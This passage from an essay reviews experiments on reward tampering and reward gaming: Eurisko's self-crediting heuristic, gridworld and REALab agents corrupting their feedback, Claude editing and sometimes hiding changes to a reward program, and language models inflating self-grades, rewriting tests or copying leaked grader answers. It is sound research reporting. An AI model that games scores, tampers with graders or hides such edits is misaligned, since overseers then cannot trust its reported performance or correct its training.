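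*Physics of RL: Toy Scaling Laws for the Emergence of Reward-Seeking* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how reward-seeking could spread. Here, a *reward-seeker* habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. If the agent does this in a fraction $p$ of episodes, its expected reward is

$$p\,s_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}$$

where $s_{\text{seek}}$ is its average reward when it reasons about reward, and $s_{\text{local}}$ is its average reward when it doesn't. If the first is higher, training increases $p$, but slowly when $p$ is small, as in the choice between working and overwriting. Meanwhile, the agent may get better at the task itself and close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common.

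Training in many environments can favor reward-seeking over task skills if reward-seeking carries over from one environment to another and task skills don't, because each added environment then reinforces it. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes to become dominant. These results come from simulations, and some of the assumptions are described in the essay as strong and unrealistic. The results also concern reasoning about reward in general. An Atari agent with only a joystick would gain little from reasoning about its score bytes, whereas an agent that could write to them directly would gain a great deal.

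Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They tested whether a language model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the *grader*, the system that scores its answers. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style, which they call the *grader gap*, shows how strongly the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

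They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. In two honesty tests, the model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task also affected the late version's behaviour much more than the early version's.

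As a check, they measured a different model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it to reward-hack. For one coding style, the model's average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. This supports the method, but the o3 trend still comes from a single training run.

The o3 result weakens the view that training leaves a model indifferent to the source of its reward. It doesn't show that the model wants reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues also count models that please the grader to protect some other goal. The tests also gave the model no stored reward to overwrite, and measured only whether it would change its answers to suit the grader.

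## Experiments in gridworlds and register environments

Several other experiments, mostly in grids and simulated rooms, involved a stored reward that the system could affect, unlike the tests on o3. The oldest was not intended to study tampering.

### Eurisko's worth scores

Eurisko was a discovery program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It searched for new concepts in fields such as number theory, circuit design and naval war games, and for new *heuristics*, rules of thumb that would help it find more concepts. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that the program kept a record for every concept and every heuristic. Each record included a *worth*, a number from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful the item had been so far. For example, Eurisko once spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and learned nothing, so it lowered the worth of its energy-gun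 record from 500 to 400. When several heuristics applied to a task and all else was equal, it chose the one with the higher worth.

Worth therefore served roughly as a reward counter, recording past success and influencing which rules would run next. Heuristics could also alter it, because they could modify other heuristics and had full access to Eurisko's own code.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but could not see why it was doing so well. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

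By Lenat's account, H59 falsified the list of discoverers that Eurisko used to assign credit, rather than writing 999 into its own record, so this was input tampering. The list fed into the score, like the waiting points in Arkanoid, so it needed protection too.

Eurisko produced many variants of its rules and favoured the ones that scored well, so a rule that happened to inflate its own score would do well whatever else it did. H59 therefore didn't need to have a high worth as its goal.

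Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because the rules could have changed any safeguard he added to the code. He finally put a small part of the program in a protected layer that the rest could not modify.

Eurisko had full access to its code, but some changes were harder to make than others. When Lenat let it modify its own control code, the result was always bugs. He reports that it succeeded in rewriting functions only when he had divided them into small labelled pieces, each a short bit of code with a known purpose. A random change to a large block of code usually broke something, much as the Atari programmers expect a stack overflow to crash a game. Adding a name to a list of discoverers is much safer, which may be why Eurisko found that edit so early.

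The story is a one-paragraph anecdote in a long paper. Lenat doesn't report how H59 arose, how often similar rules appeared, or how much the false credit contributed to its score. Eurisko wasn't a reinforcement-learning agent in the modern sense. The case is still a useful early example of a program that raised its own stored score through ordinary operation, since no one had planted the opportunity as a test.

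### A planner and a tile that changes its reward

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) deliberately gave an agent the opportunity to tamper with its reward. They used AIXIjs, a free JavaScript platform that includes an approximation of AIXI. The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, simulating many possible sequences of actions and choosing the action that leads to the best simulated results. The simulations extend a fixed number of steps ahead, called the *horizon*.

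The world is a square grid with 7 to 20 cells on each side. It contains walls and a dispenser, which gives a high reward with a set probability when the agent steps onto it. Moving costs a little, and bumping into a wall costs more. The agent knows the whole layout from the start except for the location of the dispenser. There is also a blue tile, which changes the way the agent gets its reward. Majha and colleagues tested four versions of it:

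- The tile replaces the reward signal, so the agent receives the maximum reward from then on.
- The tile replaces the reward function, so every state has the maximum reward.
- The tile replaces what the agent observes, so it seems to be surrounded by gold, the most rewarding sight in this world.
- The tile replaces the function that produces observations, so every cell appears to contain gold.

In the version that replaces the reward signal, the maximum is the largest whole number that JavaScript can represent reliably, about $10^{16}$. If a dispenser gave 100 at every step, the agent would need to stand on it for 100 trillion steps to collect as much reward as the tile gives in one step.

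The agent walked to the tile in all four versions because its simulations showed that this would bring more reward. It had learned nothing about the tile by trial and error. Majha and colleagues had predicted this behavior from causal influence diagrams. According to the same diagrams, an agent whose reward came directly from the state of the world would have no reason to use the two tiles that alter observations. A run with such an agent would have been a useful control, but Majha and colleagues don't describe one in their results.

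The agent used the tile consistently only when Majha and colleagues gave it a long enough planning horizon. If the tile is 12 steps away and the simulations stop after 8, no simulated future includes it, so the planner behaves as if it weren't there. A more capable planner therefore tampered more reliably in the same world with the same reward.

Their results section omits the horizons and how often the agent tampered at each one, so we can't tell from the experiment how much planning was needed. The substituted reward of $10^{16}$ was also far larger than anything the agent could realistically get from the dispenser, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent would tamper for a modest gain when the dispenser already gave it plenty of reward.

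An agent that doesn't plan can learn similar behaviour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, includes a garden in which the agent should water tomatoes. Its reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered in its observation. When the agent steps on a square with a bucket, every tomato looks watered. A hidden performance score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. Two standard deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect high observed reward while their true performance stayed low.

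Using the bucket counts as input tampering under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, as taping a picture to a camera lens would. The agent cannot alter the stored reward or the code that computes it, so protecting the counter would not help. Tampering in the garden also requires little capability, since an agent can wander onto the bucket by chance.

### Reward stored in the distance between two blocks

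Kumar and colleagues built REALab in the game engine Unity as a set of three-dimensional rooms, in which the agent controls an avatar and sees through its eyes. REALab has no separate reward channel, so all the feedback the agent learns from has to pass through registers, which are physical objects that the avatar can push, throw or carry.

The main type of register consists of two blocks, called the base block and the offset block. The stored number is the difference between their positions along one axis. To write a number, the platform moves the offset block to the right distance from where the base block originally stood, even if the base block has since moved. Let $b_0$ be the base block's original position and $b$ its current one. If the platform writes $v$ and the agent doesn't disturb the blocks before the next reading, that reading is

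$$(b_0 + v) - b = v + (b_0 - b)$$

Suppose the base block starts at position 0. The avatar picks up an apple, and the platform writes a reward of 1 by moving the offset block to position 1. If the avatar then pushes the offset block to position 9, the agent reads a reward of 9. The platform's next write removes the error by moving the block to its correct position.

If the avatar instead drags the base block to position −20, the platform doesn't correct it. The platform keeps placing the offset block relative to position 0, so every later reading is 20 too high, even when the avatar does nothing.

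The offset block therefore behaves like the cleaning robot's score cell, and the base block behaves like the line of code that computes the reward, although moving the base block does not change any code.

In REALab, an agent that learns from ordinary reward needs two registers. A *meter* measures the agent's true score in the simulation and writes it to one register. A program called the *feedback provider* reads that score, subtracts the previous one, and writes the difference to the other register, which the agent reads as its reward. The agent can't read the score register, but its avatar can change the values in both registers by moving their blocks.

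Disturbing the reward register would yield more reward than disturbing the score register. If the avatar moved the score register's base block so that the score read 20 too high, the next difference would include an extra 20, but later differences would be normal. The same move on the reward register would add 20 at every step. As in the one-byte world, the gain depends on whether the code bases reward on the stored number or on changes in it.

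### Three kinds of feedback in the Unlock Door task

In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 points is in another room behind a locked door, which the avatar can unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first.

Kumar and colleagues describe three agents that learn this task from different feedback. The *reward learner* receives the change in its score. The *imitation learner* receives the action that a skilled demonstrator would take, and learns to copy it. The *value-advice learner* receives an estimate of how good an action will be in the long run, and learns to choose the action with the highest estimate at each step. Neural networks that already performed the task well took the place of human advisers in the experiments.

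The reward learner ignored the apples and went straight to the registers. It moved them to new positions because moving one produced far more observed reward than any apple could.

The imitation learner collected apples and ignored the registers. In theory, it could also have gained from tampering. Fixing the register at a constant value would have made the demonstrator appear to take the same action every time, which is very easy to copy. Kumar and colleagues did not observe this and are unsure whether to expect it from this way of training. The agent adjusts its policy towards the demonstrated action at each step, and it isn't rewarded for making later demonstrations easier to copy.

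The value-advice learner's behavior fell in between. It collected apples as intended when it was far from the registers. When collecting an apple brought it next to a register, it picked the register up and carried it around, choosing each movement for its immediate effect on the reading. This agent considers only the feedback on its next action, so it had no reason to cross the room to a register, just as a short-sighted agent in the one-byte world would never start the walk to the terminal. But short-sightedness no longer protects the counter once the task brings the agent next to it.

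To measure how often agents tampered, Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number the platform had written. Besides the reward learner, they trained two agents closely related to the value-advice learner. Both learned from approval of each action, one by Q-learning and the other by a policy-gradient method. For comparison, they trained another agent on the true reward, which bypassed the registers.

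| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| true reward, bypassing the registers | 6% | 14.8 |
| reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |

The agent that bypassed the registers gained nothing from moving them but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them. The policy-gradient agent's 18% is therefore only 12 percentage points above what careless movement could produce, while the reward learner's 78% is 72 points above it.

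The approval agents tampered whenever their route to the apples brought them to a register, and only then. One agent collected apples until it met a register, threw it to get a high reading, and then finished the task. The agents' tampering rates therefore depend heavily on where the designer put the blocks. If the blocks had been in a corner with no apples, both rates would probably have been much closer to 6%. Decoupled approval, a change to this kind of training, reduced the rates further in the same rooms.

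The reward learner's observed returns were roughly 300 times as large as in the ordinary version of the task, while its true return fell to about a fifteenth. Anyone judging the agent by its observed reward would have thought it was doing very well. The large rewards also made its training unstable. Its tampering rate varied by 20% across three runs, compared with less than 3% across two runs for each of the other agents.

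The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because there were so few runs, but the gap between 78% and 6% is too large to attribute to this variation. The approval agents trained for about 100 million steps each, and the reward learner trained for three times as long. Uesato and colleagues were interested in how agents behave at the end of training, so the figures don't show how early an agent discovered the registers.

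There is less evidence on imitation. Uesato and colleagues report a tampering rate of 8% for two imitation learners, but these learned from demonstrations that did not pass through registers. When the demonstrations did, the agents performed significantly worse, which the researchers attribute mostly to how they had built the registers. The claim that imitation learners leave the blocks alone is therefore based on observing their behaviour, without a comparable tampering rate.

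### A reset button for the agent's needs

The agents that tampered in the grids and in REALab gained more observed reward than they would have by doing the task without tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a case in which doing the task yields more reward than neglecting it, however much the agent tampers, and found that the write action still ruined training.

The experiment uses a *homeostatic reward*, which imitates drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs: to see something new, to pick something up, and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step, and falls when the agent does the corresponding thing. The total drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the three numbers, so it starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. At each step, the agent earns the amount by which $D$ falls, or loses the amount by which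 it rises. As with a reward for changes in a counter, the values in between cancel over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

Here, though, the agent earns reward when the number goes down. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards like this as safer than ordinary ones, because they limit how much an agent can gain by exploiting them.

Metoyer used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. In addition to the homeostatic reward, the agent earns close to 1 for solving the task quickly and less if it takes longer.

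The agent can read its three needs as part of its observation. In half of the comparison, it can also write to them. One of its seven actions, which otherwise does nothing, resets all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode earns the full 0.75 at once. If the agent takes it again later, it recovers only what it has lost since then as its needs grew.

The reward learner was PPO, a common algorithm that Michaud and colleagues also used. Metoyer trained each agent for 2 million steps and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end. Adding the reset button reduced the number of solved runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80 in DoorKey, and from 20 of 20 to none of 20 in KeyCorridor.

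The best strategy would have been to both use the button and solve the task. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. In DoorKey, the shortest solution typically takes 17 steps, and reaching the goal that quickly earns about 0.98. An agent that presses the button once and then walks to the goal earns about 1.7, ignoring discounting. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that solving the task earned more than 0.75 in every one, at every rate of growth used in training. Metoyer ran these checks after the experiments, but they don't depend on how the agents behaved.

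The trained agents acted almost at random rather than maximizing reward. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in no more than 17%. They pressed the reset button on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14% for a completely random agent. Metoyer therefore considers it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

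Metoyer suggests an explanation that the experiments did not test. An agent that acts almost at random still presses the button often enough to keep its needs low. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93–96% of the limit on the homeostatic reward. Beyond that, agents can learn little more from this reward except when to press. The frequent small rewards from pressing may also mask the effect of the rare reward for reaching the goal. Most agents reached the goal by chance early in training, but of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had even partly learned to reach it.

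This result bears on the debate about whether training leads agents to the counter. Both the policy-gradient example and the argument about reward maximisers assume that a learner that finds the write action will use it to earn more. Here the write action did harm by letting random behaviour earn adequate reward. An incentive analysis would have missed this, because a perfect planner in the same world would press the button once or twice and then walk to the goal. Metoyer's closest parallel is a replay of the 2017 gridworlds with language models, in which the models also settled on a rewarding habit before finding better strategies.

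In one DoorKey setting, the homeostatic reward hurt learning only when the button was present. With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 agents learned the task. All 20 learned it when the homeostatic reward was added without the button, and only 1 did when the button was added too.

### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press in that same DoorKey setting.

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Steps on which the agent pressed |
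|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

The change between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 is sharp, and Metoyer tested no values in between. In a simplified grid, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so one press is still worthwhile at 0.01.

But the agents trained with PPO didn't stop at one press. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, a random agent would press about 91 times in a full episode and lose 0.91, more than the maximum homeostatic reward. The trained agents cut this to about 27 presses, a total penalty of 0.27, and still mostly failed at the task. With a penalty of 0.1, 27 presses would lose them 2.7, and the agents nearly stopped pressing. Seven of the 20 still pressed at least once per episode on average, but every one of them solved the task.

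This is encouraging, since a penalty of 0.1 is only about a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. But tampering is easy to penalise in this world because the agent does it through a single action that has no other purpose. In REALab, the designer would have to recognise which movements of the avatar disturbed a register, and in an Atari game, which series of joystick moves triggered a fault.

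### Nine predictions that failed

Metoyer had written down most of these predictions before running the experiments. The results supported 14 of the 23 hypotheses and failed to support the other nine. Several of the nine concern *farming*, in which an agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to satisfy the same need. Farming is a form of reward gaming. The unsupported hypotheses were:

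- A formula combining the growth of needs, discounting and the size of the reward would predict how many agents farm.
- Agents that receive a reward only once for each event would not count as farmers.
- Farming would take hold before the agent first found the goal.
- A larger homeostatic reward would lead to more farming, and a common way of rescaling PPO's updates would remove this effect.
- Needs that keep growing would make agents learn the task faster.
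- The same rescaling would make repeated pressing of the reset button more common.
- At a price of 0.1, agents would continue to press the button and fail the task.
- Farming would also appear in KeyCorridor.
- Many agents that reached the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task first.

The prediction about the price was badly wrong. Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to press at least once per episode and only 3 to solve the task, but 7 pressed and all 20 solved it. The last item on the list affects the interpretation. Most agents had never learned the task, so the button did not draw them away from good behaviour, as it would have if they had learned the task and then abandoned it.

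The failed prediction about repeated pressing is less informative. Every agent with the button pressed it more than five times per episode, so the measure could not detect a difference between the settings. Episodes lasted more than 600 steps, so even a random agent would easily pass this threshold.

Metoyer tested only two tasks and essentially one version of PPO. The most important untested setting is the one that encourages PPO to vary its choices, since the failed agents were already close to random. Because of a software bug, agents also received no reward for opening doors during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the world. Metoyer reports the bug but cannot say how much it affected learning. The times recorded for the predictions are self-reported, although readers can use digital fingerprints to check that the later files have not changed.

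### How easily each system could reach its reward

In most of these worlds, the write action is easy to find. An agent that chooses at random among seven actions has a 79% chance of pressing Metoyer's reset button within its first ten steps. Majha and colleagues put the blue tile on a single square whose position the planner knew, and the REALab registers stood in the rooms where the avatar collected apples. By comparison, an agent choosing at random among 18 joystick actions would almost never enter a particular ten-input exploit.

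The tampering rates therefore come from systems that had little trouble finding the write action. They are poor estimates for an agent that can reach the counter only through a long, exact sequence of ordinary moves, and none of these experiments tested such an agent.

| Experiment | What the system could change | What happened | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko, Lenat | any rule or record, and the program's code | a heuristic reached a worth of 999 by claiming credit for discoveries | one anecdote |
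| AIXIjs, Majha and colleagues | the reward or observations, by stepping on a tile | the planner used the tile reliably with a long enough horizon | enormous substituted reward; no rates in the results section |
| Tomato garden, *AI Safety Gridworlds* | its observations, by stepping on a bucket | both agents earned high observed reward but performed poorly | the bucket is one square in a small grid |
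| REALab reward learner, Uesato and colleagues | the blocks that store its feedback | tampering in 78% of episodes | three runs, with large variation |
| REALab approval learners, Uesato and colleagues | the same kind of blocks | tampering in 18% and 26% of episodes, when the route led past a register | two runs each; depends on the layout |
| MiniGrid, Metoyer | its three needs, by one action | 2 of 100 runs solved the task, compared with 91 of 100 without the reset | one learning algorithm; cause untested |

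## Language models that can reach their score or reward code

The learners in REALab and MiniGrid found the write action by moving around until their reward changed. A language model may not need to search like this. Its training text includes code and articles about reinforcement learning, so it may recognise a file that computes a reward the first time it opens one.

Developers turn a language model into an agent by running some of the text it writes as commands on a computer. The agent's reward counter is often an ordinary file, such as a stored score or a short program that returns one, and a single command can overwrite it. Programmers write commands like this every day, so a trained model can produce one as easily as any other line of code. A model typing at random would have less than a one in $10^{118}$ chance of producing a particular 60-character command.

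Read access can also be more useful to a language model than to an Atari agent. A score byte records only past points, but a grader's files may contain the correct answers or show what the grader fails to check. A model that has read them can earn reward without doing the task, even if it can't change any of the files. This is reward gaming rather than tampering, which would require a write.

### A curriculum that ended at the reward file

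In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the AI company Anthropic tested whether its language model Claude would progress from minor cheating to reward tampering without any training in tampering. The researchers trained the model in a series of environments that each offered a way to cheat. The earliest rewarded it for echoing the user's political views, a form of flattery called *sycophancy*. A later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished.

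The last environment was used only for testing, not training. A user asked how many episodes of reinforcement learning there had been. The model could open a folder that supposedly held its training code, but the answer wasn't there. The folder contained a short program labelled as the one that computes the reward. The program always returned −10, and the folder also held a check that it still did so for the message "Hi There". The researchers had told the model that it was in training and had given it a hidden scratchpad where it could plan without oversight.

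The model edited the reward program in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 728. In seven of these it also hid the edit. A control model, trained only to be helpful, never edited the program in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the training in earlier environments clearly made a difference.

Anthropic then tried to remove the behaviour. Adding training that rewarded harmless and honest answers did not significantly change how often the model tampered. Training the model not to be sycophantic substantially reduced tampering, but the model still tampered more than the control.

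### What the 45 edits were for

Readers who examined individual samples found many less alarming than the word "tampering" suggests. The model often noticed that a reward of −10 for everything made no sense, decided the program was broken, and tried to fix it. In many cases it told the user what it had done. In one sample it set the reward to 15, typed nonsense words for a while because every action would now earn 15, then returned to the user's question.

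One reader, who was working with the research team on another project, classified 25 of the 45 edits. He judged that 14 had a malign motive, and that in six of the 25 the model was clearly malign and also kept the edit from the user. At the same rates, about 25 of all 45 edits would be in the first group and about 11 in the second.

Critics also objected to the test itself. No working training system would give everything a reward of −10, and the program in the folder had no effect on Claude's training, so the model could change something labelled as its reward but not its actual reward. Critics thought this strange set-up made even the malign samples hard to interpret, since a model might edit the file simply because it was confused.

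One of the researchers replied that the user had asked only for a number, so editing the reward program and its check was objectionable whatever the model's reasons. The team had chosen a constant reward because the Claude 2-generation models were not very capable and a constant was easy for them to reason about. He agreed that the paper should have described the benign-looking samples and said that the team had cut a longer discussion of them. The team then drafted a new passage acknowledging that the model's reasoning often seemed earnest even when it tampered. The researchers maintained that their main result was unaffected, because they had set out to show only that such generalisation was possible.

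Whether the right figure is 45 or 11 may not matter much if successful edits earn reward. One participant argued that training would then reinforce the edits, so the important question is whether they happen often enough to occur during training at all. He suggested a threshold of around one in a million. Even the strictest count is far above that, at about 34 edits per 100,000 episodes. He also thought developers were very unlikely to give a model this kind of access. Another participant replied that nobody knows the threshold for a real training run, so lower rates should still be somewhat reassuring.

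### Models that grade their own answers

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained models that answered a question and then graded their own answer from 0 to 1. In one condition, this grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external check of the answer. A control condition used the external check without self-grading.

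Africa and Ting first show why inflated grades are the best policy when the grade is the reward. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. A model that always gives itself a 1 collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible return. If an honest grade averages at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1, then grading honestly once and perfectly exploiting the system afterwards falls short by at least

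$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

This minimum loss doesn't depend on $\gamma$. Even an agent that cared only about its next reward would inflate its grade immediately.

The experiments trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds with a simple policy-gradient algorithm. When Llama set its own reward on the summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the external check set the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

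Africa and Ting define *grade inflation* as the average self-assigned grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so more than half of it was present without any incentive to inflate. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 with the incentive and near zero or negative without it, so the incentive explains nearly all of it.

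When the external check set the reward, a model earned nothing extra for grading itself accurately, so training gave it little incentive to stop grading generously. This helps explain the remaining overconfidence about summaries. The measure of accuracy, ROUGE, may also exaggerate the problem, because it counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score poorly.

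Inflating grades did not always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while giving itself inflated grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat honest work and inflation as separate sources of reward. But once a model always gives itself full marks, a correct answer adds no reward. Mistral may have kept its arithmetic skill just because training did nothing to remove it.

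A reader commenting on the forum post about the study, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, noticed that Llama's arithmetic seemed to improve near the end and asked what would happen with longer training. The reply was that the improvement was within wide error bands and that the question was worth investigating. There is no obvious reason to expect a recovery, because a policy-gradient algorithm with a baseline has almost nothing to learn from if every answer earns the same reward.

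This experiment shows output tampering with a reward used to train the model, but the model didn't have to discover anything because the researchers asked it for the number. They tested only two fairly small models. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it, but they did not test this.

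### Rewriting the tests during training

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also replace the function that ran the tests, but their instructions never suggested doing so.

Both models went through the same three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds for each:

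- In roughly the first ten training steps, a large share of the models' answers replaced the test function. Most of these answers earned little, because the new function contained real checks that the model's own program failed.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with limited success.
- After about step 25, they replaced the test function again, but now with statements that printed a message and checked nothing. These answers earned full reward and soon dominated training.

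Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the models may not have been trying to cheat. Programmers often write a solution followed by tests for it, and a model that imitates them would overwrite the test function as a side effect. A model that was trying to cheat would be unlikely to write tests that its own program fails. If this is right, ordinary coding habits first led the models to overwrite the reward function, and training then favoured the versions that received more reward. This would fit the view that a policy can learn to tamper without aiming at reward from the start.

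The models returned to tampering because honest work earned too little reward. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi kept solving them and never went back to replacing the tests, but Llama, which solved fewer, did go back. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering. The rocks and diamonds example involved a similar trade-off.

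Wu and Tang also looked at the models' internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described taking an illegitimate shortcut, and measured the average difference in activity between the two. They did the same for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut measure tracked tampering most closely. It ranked a tampering answer above a non-tampering one 97% of the time, while measures for unrelated features such as formality did little better than chance. Wu and Tang infer that the models represented tampering mainly as an opportunistic shortcut. However, they defined the measure using sentences they wrote themselves, so it may also reflect something that merely accompanies shortcuts.

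This is the clearest case here of reinforcement learning leading a language model to alter its reward function without being asked. It depends on the model being able to write to its tests, which developers can normally prevent. Wu and Tang deliberately made the mistake of allowing it, and they don't present the set-up as typical.

### The safety gridworlds as text

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, which included the tomato garden and its bucket, now has a text version for language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), the model receives the grid as printed symbols and chooses a direction at each step. The prompt specifies which symbol represents the model and which moves it can make, but not its goal or how it earns reward.

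The tomato garden is the only one of these worlds designed to test tampering. In the boat race, which tests gaming, an agent earns reward for crossing arrow squares in the right direction, and it can either go round the track as intended or step back and forth over one arrow. The table gives average rewards for four models with no further training. The true reward is each world's hidden score.

| Model | Tomatoes, observed | Tomatoes, true | Boat race, observed | Boat race, true |
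|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In the tomato garden, three of the four models received much more reward than they deserved. Çağatan and Zhao consider the large gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the bucket. But the prompt mentions neither tomatoes nor reward, so a model could easily step on the bucket just to explore an unexplained symbol. GPT-5-mini also got less than a quarter of the highest possible observed reward, which is about 55. The models' moves did corrupt their feedback, but these results are weak evidence that the corruption was deliberate.

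The boat race results don't show successful reward maximisation either. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two squares and earned less observed reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its true reward from −9.1 to 22.0, so its poor performance was partly due to missing instructions.

High true reward can be just as misleading. In another world, a square may switch the agent off, and the agent should not interfere with the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on the hidden measure because it mistook the square for an item to collect and walked into it.

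Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They did not train any on the tomato garden, so these results concern gaming rather than tampering. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models settled on stepping back and forth, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned an observed reward of 24.1 by completing laps, so stepping back and forth was rewarded almost as highly as racing.

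In a world called Absent Supervisor, the observed reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden true reward always penalizes it. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged −50 on observed reward and −56 on true reward. After training, two of three runs reached about 25 on observed reward and 10 on true reward. Training greatly improved true performance in those runs but widened the gap between the two measures from 6 points to about 15.

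Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence, because a model that can already read the grid heads for the nearest source of reward and never tries the alternative that would score better on the hidden measure. They tried crediting individual steps more precisely, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its history, and rewarding more varied output. None of these solved the problem, and the strongest reward for variety made the models incoherent.

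### Scorers in the agent's workspace

The gridworlds are simple, and their prompts leave out the goal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models clear instructions for more realistic work, such as searching server logs and speeding up programs. The files that scored the work were often in the same workspace as the task, as they are in some widely used tests of coding agents. The models were not trained during the benchmark, so an exploit could raise a measured score but not a reward that they would learn from.

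Thaman counted six kinds of exploit, only one of which is tampering as defined here, meaning changing the code or data used to evaluate the work. Across all six kinds, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two most common kinds were skipping required steps (31% of exploits) and using leaked answers (24%), so tampering made up at most 24%. Tampering was the main kind of exploit for OpenAI's o3, which had an overall exploit rate of 11.8%.

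Two of Thaman's examples show how much a model can gain by reading files, without altering the scorer. In one, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight commands. It looked through the folder, found a file meant only for the grader that listed the answers, and copied them using two commands. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the submission checker, worked out that the checker never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

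Reinforcement learning may make exploits more common. DeepSeek-V3 shares its architecture and initial training with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but its later training put much less emphasis on reinforcement learning, and its exploit rate was only 0.6%. Thaman notes that the later training of the two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

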